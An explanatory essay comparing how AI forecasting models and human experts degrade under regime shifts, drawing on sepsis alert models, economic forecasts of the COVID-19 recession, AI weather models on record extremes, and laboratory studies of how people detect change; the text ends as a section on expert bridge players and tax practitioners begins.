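# Do AI systems fail more abruptly than human experts when conditions change?

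## What it means to fail abruptly when conditions change

Forecasting models and human experts both learn from past cases and do worse when new cases stop resembling the old ones. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, less than a month after its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the model because nurses reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the share of patients setting off an alert each day had risen from 9% to 21% within weeks, though they did not measure whether the alerts were right.

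*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 opinion column in Communications of the ACM, gives the usual argument that AI systems fail more abruptly than human experts when conditions change. It holds that a neural network's internal rules are fixed once training ends, so the network cannot detect that its setting has changed or warn its user, whereas people are good at reading context. But this weakness may not be unique to machines. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines brittleness as a rapid fall-off in performance once events push a system past the limits of what it can handle, and applies the word to organisations as well as equipment. People under production pressure can explain away evidence that their approach has stopped working, and Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

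### Kinds of change

A regime shift is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, so that relations learned from the past no longer hold. If the tenants of an office tower switch to working from home for good, the sandwich shop downstairs has entered a new regime, and its last ten years of sales are no longer a good guide to future sales. Economists call the point where the change occurs a structural break. As *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (2026) recounts, they have long had statistical tests to date such breaks, but many of these methods work on a completed data series, so they are little help to a forecaster while the change is happening.

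Two narrower terms describe what has changed. If x is the features of a case and y is its outcome, P(x) is how common each kind of case is, and P(y|x) is how likely an outcome is for a given kind of case.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(y|x), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

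In a concept shift, the probability of an outcome given the inputs, P(y|x), itself changes. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the example of a new strain of illness that makes the same symptoms point to a different disease. Because of COVID-19, a family doctor would have interpreted a fever and a dry cough differently in April 2020 than in April 2019.

Each strict definition assumes that only one thing changes, which is seldom true in practice. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, observes that most real shifts alter the features, the outcomes and the relation between them together. This happened at Michigan, where the pandemic changed both who was in the hospital and what a fever implied about bacterial sepsis, according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) in *The Clinician and Dataset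 Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. Even specialists confuse the labels. Khan and Sadaoui appear to swap them in their card-fraud example, where they give holiday shopping as the changed relation and fraudsters' new tactics as the changed mix.

Here, "drift" means a decline in a deployed model's performance over time, whether gradual or sudden, that results from a change in the data. Much of this technical literature uses the word for the change itself.

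### Size, speed, warning and recovery

"Abrupt" can describe several features of a failure that need to be measured separately. These include the size of the drop in performance, meaning how much worse the forecaster does at its worst point, and the speed of the drop.

A forecaster's performance can decline at a different speed from the change in the world that causes the decline. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines the width of a change as the time between its start and its end, and calls the change abrupt when the width is zero. A tariff, for example, can change overnight but spoil a sales forecast only months later, when the old contracts run out.

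Slow declines can also add up to serious losses. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* followed a sepsis model built on intensive-care records from 2008–2010. By 2017–2019, in a typical group of 100 patients, the model produced seven more false alarms and missed one more case than it had at the start.

The third component is warning, meaning whether any signal reaches the user before errors accumulate. A large, fast drop in performance with a warning may do less harm than a moderate one that goes unnoticed for a year. The warning may come from the forecaster, as when an expert admits that a case is beyond their expertise, or from someone monitoring the results. Some models have warnings built in. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that marks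 unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" and withholds its prediction.

Recovery time is a fourth quantity, and it can matter more than the depth of the drop. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) gives formulas that work for any forecaster. They use p, which is performance at each moment divided by performance before the shock. The depth of the drop is 1 minus the lowest value of p. The accumulated loss is the average shortfall of p below 1 over the whole period of observation. Recovery is the first lasting return to a chosen fraction of the old level, and Liu uses 90%. For example, two forecasters who are right 80% of the time might both fall to 40%. If one is back to normal after two weeks and the other is still at 40% after ten, both have a depth of 0.5, but their accumulated losses over the ten weeks are 0.1 and 0.5.

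### Measures of performance

The studies of different fields score forecasters in different ways. These are the measures that come up most often, with invented numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation ratio | Error after the shift divided by error before it, for the same forecaster and task | Average error goes from 2 points to 6, a ratio of 3 |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and how often the forecaster is right | Of 100 days with a stated 70% chance of rain, about 70 are wet |
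| Coverage | Share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals | Twenty 95% intervals should catch 19 outcomes; if they catch 12, coverage is 60% |
| AUROC | Chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing | At 0.86, the septic patient has the higher score in 86 of 100 random pairs |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are correct | 30 correct alarms out of 200 is 15% |

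Coverage below the stated level is a sign of overconfidence, as *EpiFlow* (2026) notes. But a forecaster can raise coverage by stating intervals too wide to be useful. Epidemiologists therefore use the weighted interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) set out for COVID-19 forecasts in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. It penalizes both width and misses, so lower scores are better. For a 90% interval from 80 to 120, the penalty is the width, 40, if the outcome falls inside. An outcome of 130 adds 20 for each of the 10 units by which the interval missed, for a total of 240. The full score is a weighted average of these penalties over several intervals, plus the error of the central forecast.

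A model can do well on one of the two measures for alarm systems and badly on the other. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a model with an AUROC of 0.86 had a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. That value was low mostly because only 3.3% of the hospital stays involved sepsis. If that share doubled and the model detected sepsis as well as before, its positive predictive value would rise to about 26%. So a shock that changes how common a disease is will change this number even if the model's quality stays the same. AUROC has the opposite problem, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every patient's score rose by the same amount, AUROC would not change, even though many more patients would set off alarms.

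### What a fair comparison needs

A person and a model can be compared fairly only if they forecast the same target. An economist who predicts the first official estimate of GDP has a different target from a model scored against the figure as revised two years later.

The AI system and the human experts also need the same information on the same date, which is hard to arrange. Researchers often run a backtest, in which a present-day system "predicts" events that have already happened. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe how later knowledge can leak into these tests. When they searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, a hint about the pandemic that no expert had at the time. Old company accounts can also include later corrections, as Enron's do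 in many databases. When test questions come from public forecasting sites, a language model may be copying the human forecasts it is supposed to compete with.

Leakage of this kind can even make models appear to fail abruptly when they have not. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) used the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, where zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Language models averaged 0.11 on questions that resolved before their training data ended and 0.24 on later ones. The jump came at each model's own training cutoff, which fell on a different date for each model. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two sets, so the later questions were hardly more difficult. The models' scores worsened because the answers to the later questions were not in their training data.

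Some declines after a cutoff are real. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) looked only at questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, where leakage was impossible, and four of five leading models still did significantly better on the earlier ones. They attribute this to recency: a model legitimately has more information about times close to its cutoff, and that information goes stale. Staleness is a real weakness, so the comparison should include its effects but exclude those of leakage.

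The last requirement is a naive benchmark, because a shock makes the task harder for everyone. The benchmark is usually a rule that repeats the last known value, as in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026). *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) divided the scores of both people and computational models by the score of such a rule, which puts them on one scale. Some invented forecasts of weekly hospital admissions, with errors measured in patients, show why this matters.

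| Forecaster | Error before | Error after | Degradation ratio | Error relative to naive rule, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | 50 | 5.0 | 0.17, then 0.33 |
| Expert | 40 | 80 | 2.0 | 0.67, then 0.53 |
| Naive rule | 60 | 150 | 2.5 | 1, then 1 |

The model did far worse than the expert by the degradation ratio, but it is still the better choice by size of error, since it misses by 50 patients and the expert by 80. Both errors grew by the same amount, 40 patients. The last column shows that the model lost part of its advantage over a trivial rule while the expert gained some. A study that reports only one of these measures could therefore favor the model, the expert or neither. The same increase in error produces a larger ratio for whoever started with the smaller error, so a study that reports the ratio should also report the raw errors.

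If the shock is a single step, the naive rule of repeating the last value forecasts very badly for one period and then reasonably well again, so every other forecaster's score relative to it swings too.

### Which AI system, and which expert

A frozen model keeps the same parameters until someone retrains it. This has been the norm in medicine. In 2019 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, noted that the AI devices it had cleared were typically "locked", and Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, still described the market that way in December 2024. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that such a system adapts only when people notice the pattern in its errors, diagnose it and retrain the model. Its recovery time therefore depends on how quickly staff do this.

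A model that is regularly retrained, whether on a schedule or after an alarm, can recover without anyone noticing that anything was wrong. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) cites an experiment by Bifet in which rebuilding a model at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than using any of the drift detectors tested.

Language models can use current information even though their parameters may be as fixed as a sepsis model's. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) cites evidence that their performance declines on text written after their training cutoff. But a user can include this morning's news in the prompt, and *Regime-aware financial volatility forecasting via in-context learning* (2026) studies how such models might adapt to new market conditions through their prompts. The leading forecasting systems of 2026 search for recent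 reports before they answer. Several of them are now statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the finding of parity relies on extrapolation.

"Human expert" also needs a careful definition. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the best language model had a Brier score of 0.122, about the same as the general public's 0.121 and clearly worse than the 0.096 of the superforecasters' median forecast. That model had also seen the crowd's forecasts on some of the questions. A median of many people's forecasts is hard to beat because individual errors partly cancel, so comparing a single model with it may be unfair to the model.

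Comparing teams can give a different result from comparing individuals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters statistically tied with a team of the ten best bots, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A finding about a panel does not apply to a doctor or analyst working alone, which is more common in practice.

The third comparison is with an expert using a model. *Programming Prescience* (2026) cites research by Schoenegger and colleagues in which people with AI assistance did as well as people without it, and possibly better. When conditions change, the expert may catch the model's mistakes or adopt them. Finlayson and colleagues mention radiologists who detected less disease because they relied too heavily on detection software.

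Several kinds of evidence bear on this question. Theory can explain why a model and a person might fail differently, but not how often they do. Laboratory experiments change a rule at a known moment, so they can measure the speed of failure and recovery precisely, but their tasks are much simpler than real jobs. Forecasting records from economic crises and epidemics compare experts with models when the stakes are real, though each crisis is a single case. Studies of deployed systems show what happened in hospitals, shops and power grids, but usually have no human forecast for comparison. Most of the COVID-19 evidence concerns models fitted once to tables of past data, and it applies only loosely to systems that can read the news.

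## Why a trained model and an expert might break differently

Models might break more sharply than experts because a frozen model keeps using the same fitted mapping from inputs to forecasts after conditions change. It may not produce a sensible forecast for an event outside its training data. If people change their behavior in response to a new policy, the relationships the model learned go out of date, and features that used to predict well can push forecasts in the wrong direction. Many sites also run copies of the same model, so all of them can go wrong in the same week. An expert could in principle avoid these problems by reading about the change and reasoning about its effects. Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others.

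### Forecasts outside the range of past data

A regression tree sorts past cases into groups by their features. For a new case, it predicts the average outcome of the group the case falls into. Suppose a forecaster uses a tree to predict monthly changes in hours worked from an index of business confidence. In six past months the index stood at 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and hours changed by −1.5%, −1.0%, −0.5%, 0%, 0.5% and 1.0%. A tree that keeps at least three months in each group splits them at an index of 47.5. It then predicts −1.0% whenever the index is below 47.5 and 0.5% whenever it is above.

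Now a lockdown pushes the index down to 10, and hours fall by 10%. The tree still predicts −1.0%. Even a tree with a separate group for every month could not predict anything below −1.5%, the worst outcome in its data, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it. A straight line through the same six points predicts −4.0%, which is also much too mild but at least lower than any outcome in the data.

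*Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) reports that this limit applies to boosted trees and to random forests, which average many trees. It does not apply to neural networks, kernel ridge regression or the macroeconomic random forest, a variant that fits a small linear regression inside each group instead of taking an average. Kernel ridge regression has a different limit. It builds a forecast from past months according to their similarity to the present one. With the kernel in this study, similarity shrinks to zero with distance, so the forecast for a month unlike any in the past drifts back toward zero change.

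The economists tried these methods on UK data through the autumn of 2020 and re-estimated every model each month, so none stayed fixed for long. In forecasts of hours worked one month ahead, the macroeconomic random forests had squared errors 22% to 31% below those of a simple autoregression, which predicts a series from its own recent values. The other nonlinear models did 5% to 50% worse than the autoregression, and the linear models did worse still. The neural network could extrapolate in principle, but it badly missed the shock.

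Extrapolation can also predict disasters that never happen. The ridge regression that had forecast employment best before the pandemic predicted a collapse in 2020 that did not come. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note that the cap on a tree's forecasts can usefully guard against implausible values. An economist who knows that the government has closed the shops can predict an unprecedented fall, but past data offer little help in estimating its size.

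### AI weather models on record-breaking events

Weather offers a much larger test of extrapolation than a single recession, although it compares AI with physics-based computer models rather than with people. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and those equations apply equally to record-breaking weather. AI weather models are neural networks trained on a few decades of past weather. Because the laws of physics do not change when weather breaks a record, this is a test of extreme covariate shift and provides little evidence about concept shift.

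In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one version of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained a second version on the same data without any sample that contained a strong tropical cyclone, roughly Category 3 or above. They then tested both on 20 Category 5 storms. Lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and these storms reached pressures below 970 hectopascals (hPa). The second version's training data included no pressures below 988 hPa in the tropics, and its forecasts barely got below 980. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in that data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

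The same version predicted everyday global weather and storm paths as well as the full version did, so ordinary accuracy checks would have shown no problem. A smaller training set was not the cause, since removing a random quarter of the data did no harm.

The failure was milder when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean. The model could then forecast Category 5 storms there with some skill, because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this "translocation" in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), and think it explains a successful forecast for Dubai. In April 2024 the area around the city had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the maximum in the training data for that area was 33 mm. The AI model GraphCast forecast 55 mm five days ahead. Its training data included storms of the same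 type in other regions that were at least as wet. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by retraining GraphCast without those storms. A second AI model, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm.

These results suggest a narrower version of the extrapolation argument. A model may handle an event that has no local precedent if its training data contain something similar from another place. But in early 2020, a model of British shop sales had no earlier national lockdown anywhere in its data.

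Larger studies of record-breaking weather disagree. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected cases where a place broke its record for the calendar month, including more than 160,000 heat records in 2020. The leading AI models mostly beat HRES, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' high-resolution physics-based model, over all days, but HRES did better on the record-breaking cases at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their predictions had a soft cap.

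Two studies from October 2026 dispute that reading. The AI models in the test were trained to minimize squared error, so the single number each one gave was an estimate of the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a day is equally likely to reach 38, 40 or 42°C and the old record is 41°C. The correct forecast of the average is 40°C, which is 2°C too low on the days that set a record, even though no better average was possible. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that even for an ideal forecast of this kind, the shortfall can grow with the margin by which the record is broken. HRES has a different target because it simulates one possible future rather than averaging over many.

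Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting cases by their outcome causes problems, so they also tried selecting cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record. HRES still performed better, but that check still compares an average with a single simulation. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), Van Velthoven and colleagues compared HRES with the same three leading AI models after giving every forecast the same kind of statistical recalibration. They report that the AI forecasts then often contained more information about extremes than HRES did.

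Another solution is to compare ensembles, sets of several dozen forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) does this for heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures, depending on the lead time, were above every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. For the AI system WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for whether a record would be broken was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's.

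A standard statistical correction closed some of that gap. It cut the physics ensemble's complete misses to between 9% and 16%, though the AI systems kept better Brier scores. The ranking also depended on which dataset was used to check the forecasts. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, the physics ensemble did better on some measures. When they used readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI systems did better again, but about half of the station records were still above every AI forecast.

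Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested forecasts beyond the old records. In two-day forecasts, four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble by 18% to 34% at the old heat record, on a score that covers both how likely temperatures are to exceed a threshold and by how much. At two local standard deviations above the record, their advantage was 55% to 62%. However, only 28 observations were that extreme, and most of the gain came from cases where such heat did not occur and the physics ensemble had overestimated its probability. For wind, some of the AI systems lost their advantage at longer lead times and more extreme thresholds.

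Results for tropical cyclones are similarly mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast location better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. But it underestimated peak winds, which the physics ensemble forecast more accurately. The magazine Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now also testing probabilistic AI models.

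The claim that AI weather models cannot forecast beyond the historical record is therefore too strong. But the FourCastNet experiment is still good evidence that a model can show no sign of trouble in normal conditions and then fail badly on a kind of event entirely absent from its training data.

### Policies that change behavior

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people take the new policy into account when they make decisions. The usual example of this "Lucas critique" is the link between inflation and unemployment. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower in years of higher inflation. A government that relied on this relation might allow more inflation to create jobs. But once workers expect prices to rise faster, they ask for higher wages, and the extra jobs disappear. A model fitted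 to the earlier years would still predict those jobs.

This is a kind of concept shift, and it is not limited to machine learning. Economists designed the models that Lucas criticized, and a policymaker's rule of thumb can go out of date in the same way. An expert has an advantage because a new policy usually comes with an announcement, which the expert can think through before any data arrive.

The employment forecasts of 2020 are a likely example. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attribute the mild response of UK unemployment to government intervention. The government was paying up to 80% of the wages of staff whom employers kept on without work, which gave employers good reason not to dismiss them. In earlier recessions employment had fallen with output, and a model fitted to those years had no input describing the new scheme. An economist who had read about it could at least have predicted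 that fewer people than usual would lose their jobs. A language model with access to the news could also read about such a scheme, so this weakness mainly affects models that work from tables of numbers.

### Features that stop predicting

More training data normally improves a model, but it can make the model worse when conditions change. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024) worked out when this happens in ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, if the true coefficients change after training.

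Suppose ten equally important features each account for one unit of variation in an outcome, and after a shift only four of them still matter. An untrained model that always predicts the average misses the four units that those features explain. A model trained on unlimited data from before the shift gets those four right, but it also responds to the other six, which adds six units of error and makes it worse than the untrained model. The trained model does better only when more than half of the features still matter. With seven, for example, it would have three units of error and the untrained model would have seven.

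The general result uses two numbers. Let κ be the length of the new coefficient vector divided by the length of the old one, β, and let θ be the angle between them. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the error apart from noise is:

- κ²‖β‖² with no training data
- (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)‖β‖² with unlimited training data

The second error is larger whenever κ cos θ is below 1/2. In that case, with the ridge penalty that was best for the old regime, any amount of old data does harm, and more of it does more harm. In the example with ten features, κ cos θ is the share of features that still work.

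The UK study has a similar case. Its training data included only one recession, in 2008–09, when output and housing prices fell together. Most of the machine-learning methods therefore predicted a large drop in housing prices in 2020, but prices dipped only mildly and then recovered. Linear models with many inputs had squared errors well over ten times those of the benchmark. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues remark that an economist had information the algorithms lacked, that the joint collapse of 2008–09 was more an exception than a rule.

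Systems that learn from their prompts can have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to solve regression problems from examples in the input. When the concept shift was strong, adding more old examples could make the predictions worse. Current information in a prompt may therefore help a language model, but a long history from before the change may not. The same arithmetic applies to a person who weighs cues by long experience, so a veteran who keeps relying on the old cues could do worse than a novice.

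### One model in many places

"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many institutions rely on the same model. Suppose each of 100 hospitals depends on a doctor who has a 10% chance of misjudging a new disease, and the doctors' mistakes are independent. About ten hospitals will misjudge it, and there is almost no chance that more than 30 will. If all 100 instead run copies of one model with the same 10% chance of error, and see the same kinds of patients, the expected number of failures is still ten. But there is now a 10% chance that every hospital fails at once, leaving none that could take the others' patients or notice that its own results differ from theirs.

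Copies of a model also lose the benefit of averaging. If n forecasters each have errors with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard deviation of their average error is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If 25 analysts typically miss by 10 points and their errors are independent, their average typically misses by 2 points. If 25 copies of one model typically miss by 10 points and make identical errors (ρ = 1), their average also misses by 10.

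This advantage depends on experts disagreeing. Economists learn from the same textbooks, watch the same data releases and read one another's forecasts, and being wrong along with everyone else can be safer for their careers. If the correlation between the analysts' errors is 0.5, their average forecast is off by about 7.2 points, and most of the benefit is lost.

Models from different developers are not independent either. Zhang and colleagues found that AI weather models' forecasts of whether a record would be broken were positively correlated, and concluded that the models tend to make errors on the same events. They suggest that shared training data may be the reason. Buying models from several vendors may therefore protect against errors less than it appears to.

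Using identical copies of one model has some advantages. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, notes that variety among human operators gives some assurance against a failure of the whole fleet but makes it impractical to test every operator in depth. Engineers can test a single model much more thoroughly, and when they find a fault, they can send the same correction to every site.

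### How sharply performance falls

Lohn argues mainly against the word "brittle", which implies very good performance within certain limits and a rapid fall-off outside them. Lohn says neither part clearly describes neural networks, because they make too many errors under normal conditions to meet the standards for safety-critical equipment, and they decline only gradually as conditions change.

Lohn damaged 1,000 photographs in ten ways, such as blur, noise and darkening, at ten levels of severity, and ran five standard image classifiers on them. Accuracy fell gradually in many cases and suddenly in some. Two of the classifiers were comparatively stable when the brightness changed, and two others when there was noise. Many small obstructions reduced accuracy more than one large one covering the same share of the picture. Brittleness in these tests depended on the combination of a model and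 a particular change, so calling a model brittle makes little sense without specifying the change.

Lohn cites published results that compare people with Deep Speech 2, an early neural network for transcribing speech, but did not test people on the photographs. The speech figures are the percentage of words that people and the model each got wrong, and the degradation ratios compare each error rate with the one for the clean recordings in the first row.

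| Speech | AI error | Human error | AI ratio | Human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud | 3.1% | 5.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.9% | 4.9% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Indian accents | 22.9% | 22.2% | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Real background noise | 21.6% | 11.8% | 7.0 | 2.4 |

Lohn interprets these results as showing that the system declined gradually, and by about as much as people did. That fits the results for Indian accents, where both error rates ended up at about 22%. But with background noise, the system's error rose by 18 percentage points and the human error by 7, so people were more robust in absolute terms as well as by the ratio. The comparison may also overstate the system's robustness, since its training data may have included similar accents and noise.

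These are also covariate shifts, because the right transcript of a sentence stays the same however noisy the room is. Concept shift does more harm to a model, but the theory does not predict abrupt failure there either. In the ridge regression example, each additional feature that stops working adds one unit of error to the fully trained model. When such a model fails suddenly, the most likely reason is that many relations changed at once, as they did in March 2020.

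A gradual decline in one test is still only weak evidence that a model will decline gradually under other conditions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think*, tested models across a wide range of shifts and found that robustness at one degree of shift may not hold at another. They also found that CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, could be sensitive to even very small shifts in a new task. A hospital that tests a model on patients from a neighboring county learns little about how the model would perform in a pandemic.

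However, a model can be retrained after conditions change. This can be fast when new outcomes arrive quickly, as they do for a retailer that records thousands of sales a day, but it is slower when they arrive once a month. If the forecaster in the earlier example adds the lockdown month to the data and refits the tree, the lowest group will contain changes of −10%, −1.5% and −1.0%. The tree will predict their average, −4.2%, for the next month of lockdown. An economist who had seen the first month's figure would probably start from −10%.

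## Experiments on people whose rules change

Most changes are harder to recognize than a national lockdown, and people underreact to some signs of change and overreact to others. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) gives a business example of each. In the late 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad, and it lost its lead in the American market. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to a manufacturing method that used X-rays. Xerox put significant resources into the same method, but the expected shift in the industry did not come.

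Stories like these are easy to tell in hindsight. Massey and Wu measured how well people detect change, using a task in which the correct answer is known at every step.

### A task with a known correct answer

A computer draws colored balls from one of two urns. The red urn holds mostly red balls and the blue urn mostly blue ones. Every trial begins with the red urn. Before each draw, including the first, the computer has a fixed chance q, the switching probability, of switching to the blue urn. After a switch, it stays there for the rest of the trial. The signal strength, s, is the share of balls in each urn that match the urn's color, and is set to 60%, 75% or 90%.

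Participants see ten balls, one at a time, and after each ball they state the probability that the switch has happened. The screen shows q and s throughout, so participants, unlike forecasters in a real crisis, know how often the regime changes and how reliable each signal is.

Suppose the first ball is blue. Either the computer has switched and drawn a typical ball from the blue urn, which has probability qs, or it has not switched and has drawn an untypical ball from the red urn, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − s). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a switch is the first of these as a share of the total:

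P(switch | blue ball) = qs / [qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)]

If q is 10% and s is 90%, both products are 0.09, so the answer is 50%. If q is 1% and s is 60%, the products are 0.006 and 0.396, and the answer is about 1.5%. The same blue ball should therefore produce very different beliefs in the two settings.

For later balls, if p is the probability after the previous ball that the switch has already happened, then p + (1 − p)q replaces q in the formula, because the computer has had another chance to switch. A second blue ball raises the probability to 92% in the first setting and to about 4% in the second.

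A frozen model is like a participant who believes that q is zero. The formula then gives zero however many blue balls appear.

### System neglect

People react to blue balls, but they adjust too little for the setting. Massey and Wu call this system neglect: people respond mainly to the signal and less to the system that produced it. It is like being impressed by a glowing letter of recommendation without asking whether its author praises everyone. System neglect predicts that, compared with the Bayesian answer, people will react most strongly when signals are weak and switches are rare, and least strongly when signals are precise and switches are common.

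In the first experiment, 40 people recruited at the University of Chicago each completed 18 trials with varying settings. With a 20% switching probability and 90% signals, the correct response to a blue ball under Bayes' rule was typically to raise the probability by 23 percentage points, and people raised it by 12. With a 2% switching probability and 60% signals, the correct increase was 6 points, and people raised it by 2. The shortfall was larger in the first setting, as the theory predicts, but the two shortfalls were similar in proportion, so these averages alone are not strong evidence.

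A statistical model fitted to all the answers gives clearer support. People behaved roughly as if a switching probability of 2% were 3.4% and one of 20% were 10%, so they treated a tenfold difference as about threefold.

In another experiment, 50 students predicted the color of the next ball instead of stating a probability. An ideal forecaster predicts blue as soon as the blue urn is more likely than the red one. On average, students first predicted blue when the probability that the urn had switched was 11% with weak signals and rare switches, and 90% with precise signals and frequent switches. The 90% figure somewhat exaggerates the delay, because a single blue ball in that setting raises the probability from well below 50% to about 75%, so even an ideal forecaster would not start predicting blue at exactly 50%.

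People reacted too much or too little overall depending on the kind of answer they had to give. Those who stated probabilities mostly adjusted them too little, while those who predicted a color changed their predictions 42% more often than the ideal forecaster did. Professionals often face choices of the second kind, such as whether to change a treatment or sell a stock, so the laboratory evidence does not support a general claim that people are slow to notice change.

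### Whether people learn to detect change

Participants in these experiments had little chance to get used to any one setting. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) therefore gave each of 240 students a single combination of switching probability and signal strength for 20 trials. After each trial, the students found out when the switch had happened.

The students learned very little. They earned $11.05 on average, compared with $12.95 for the Bayesian answers and $8.00 for answering 50% every time. Over the session, 131 of the 240 students improved relative to the Bayesian answers to the same sequences, which is not clearly more than the half expected by chance. System neglect was strongest in the first four trials but persisted in the last four, when 40 of 48 comparisons between settings went in the predicted direction. Most of the learning took place with 90% signals.

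Li and colleagues attribute the difference between settings to the consistency of the feedback. With 90% signals and rare switches, the strategy that would have earned the most on one sequence also earned nearly the maximum on most others. With 75% signals and a 10% switching probability, the best strategy for one sequence could lose money on another. Similarly, a forecaster may learn little from a single crisis, because the response that would have worked best in that crisis can work poorly in the next. Feedback outside the laboratory also tends to come later and be harder to interpret.

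### A replication and other explanations

In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner and ran two control experiments with 30 people each. They found the same pattern. Participants treated switching probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10% as if they were about 4%, 5% and 7%. Activity in a network of frontal and parietal areas reflected how sensitive each person was to signal strength, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, reflected how sensitive they were to the switching probability. This suggests where the brain handles the two quantities but does not explain why people give them too little weight.

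One reviewer, whose comments the journal eLife published with the paper, argued that other processes could produce the same results. People are bad at reasoning with percentages, so some may have ignored or misread the numbers on the screen. They may have shifted their stated beliefs toward 50%. Or they may have treated each switching probability as closer than it was to the average of those they had seen in the experiment.

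Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had already dealt with many of these concerns. In one of the 2005 experiments, 32 undergraduates saw sequences chosen so that the correct final answer was about the same, near 40%, 50% or 60%, in every setting. A habit of answering close to 50% would have led to similar errors in every setting. Instead, their answers were too high when signals were weak and switches rare, and too low when signals were precise and switches common. The students who predicted colors did not have to report any probabilities, and they also showed system neglect.

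These results do not rule out a pull toward average values. The learning study is better evidence on this because each student saw only one setting and had no other values to average. The pattern was somewhat weaker there than in 2005, but it persisted. Students could still have brought in assumptions from everyday life about how often things change. Under any of these explanations, people distinguish too little between stable and unstable conditions, which is the finding that matters for a comparison with models.

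### Bridge players and tax practitioners

The people in these experiments were students and other volunteers, not experts. Experts know more than beginners, but they have also practiced their methods for longer, which could make it harder for them to adapt when the rules change.

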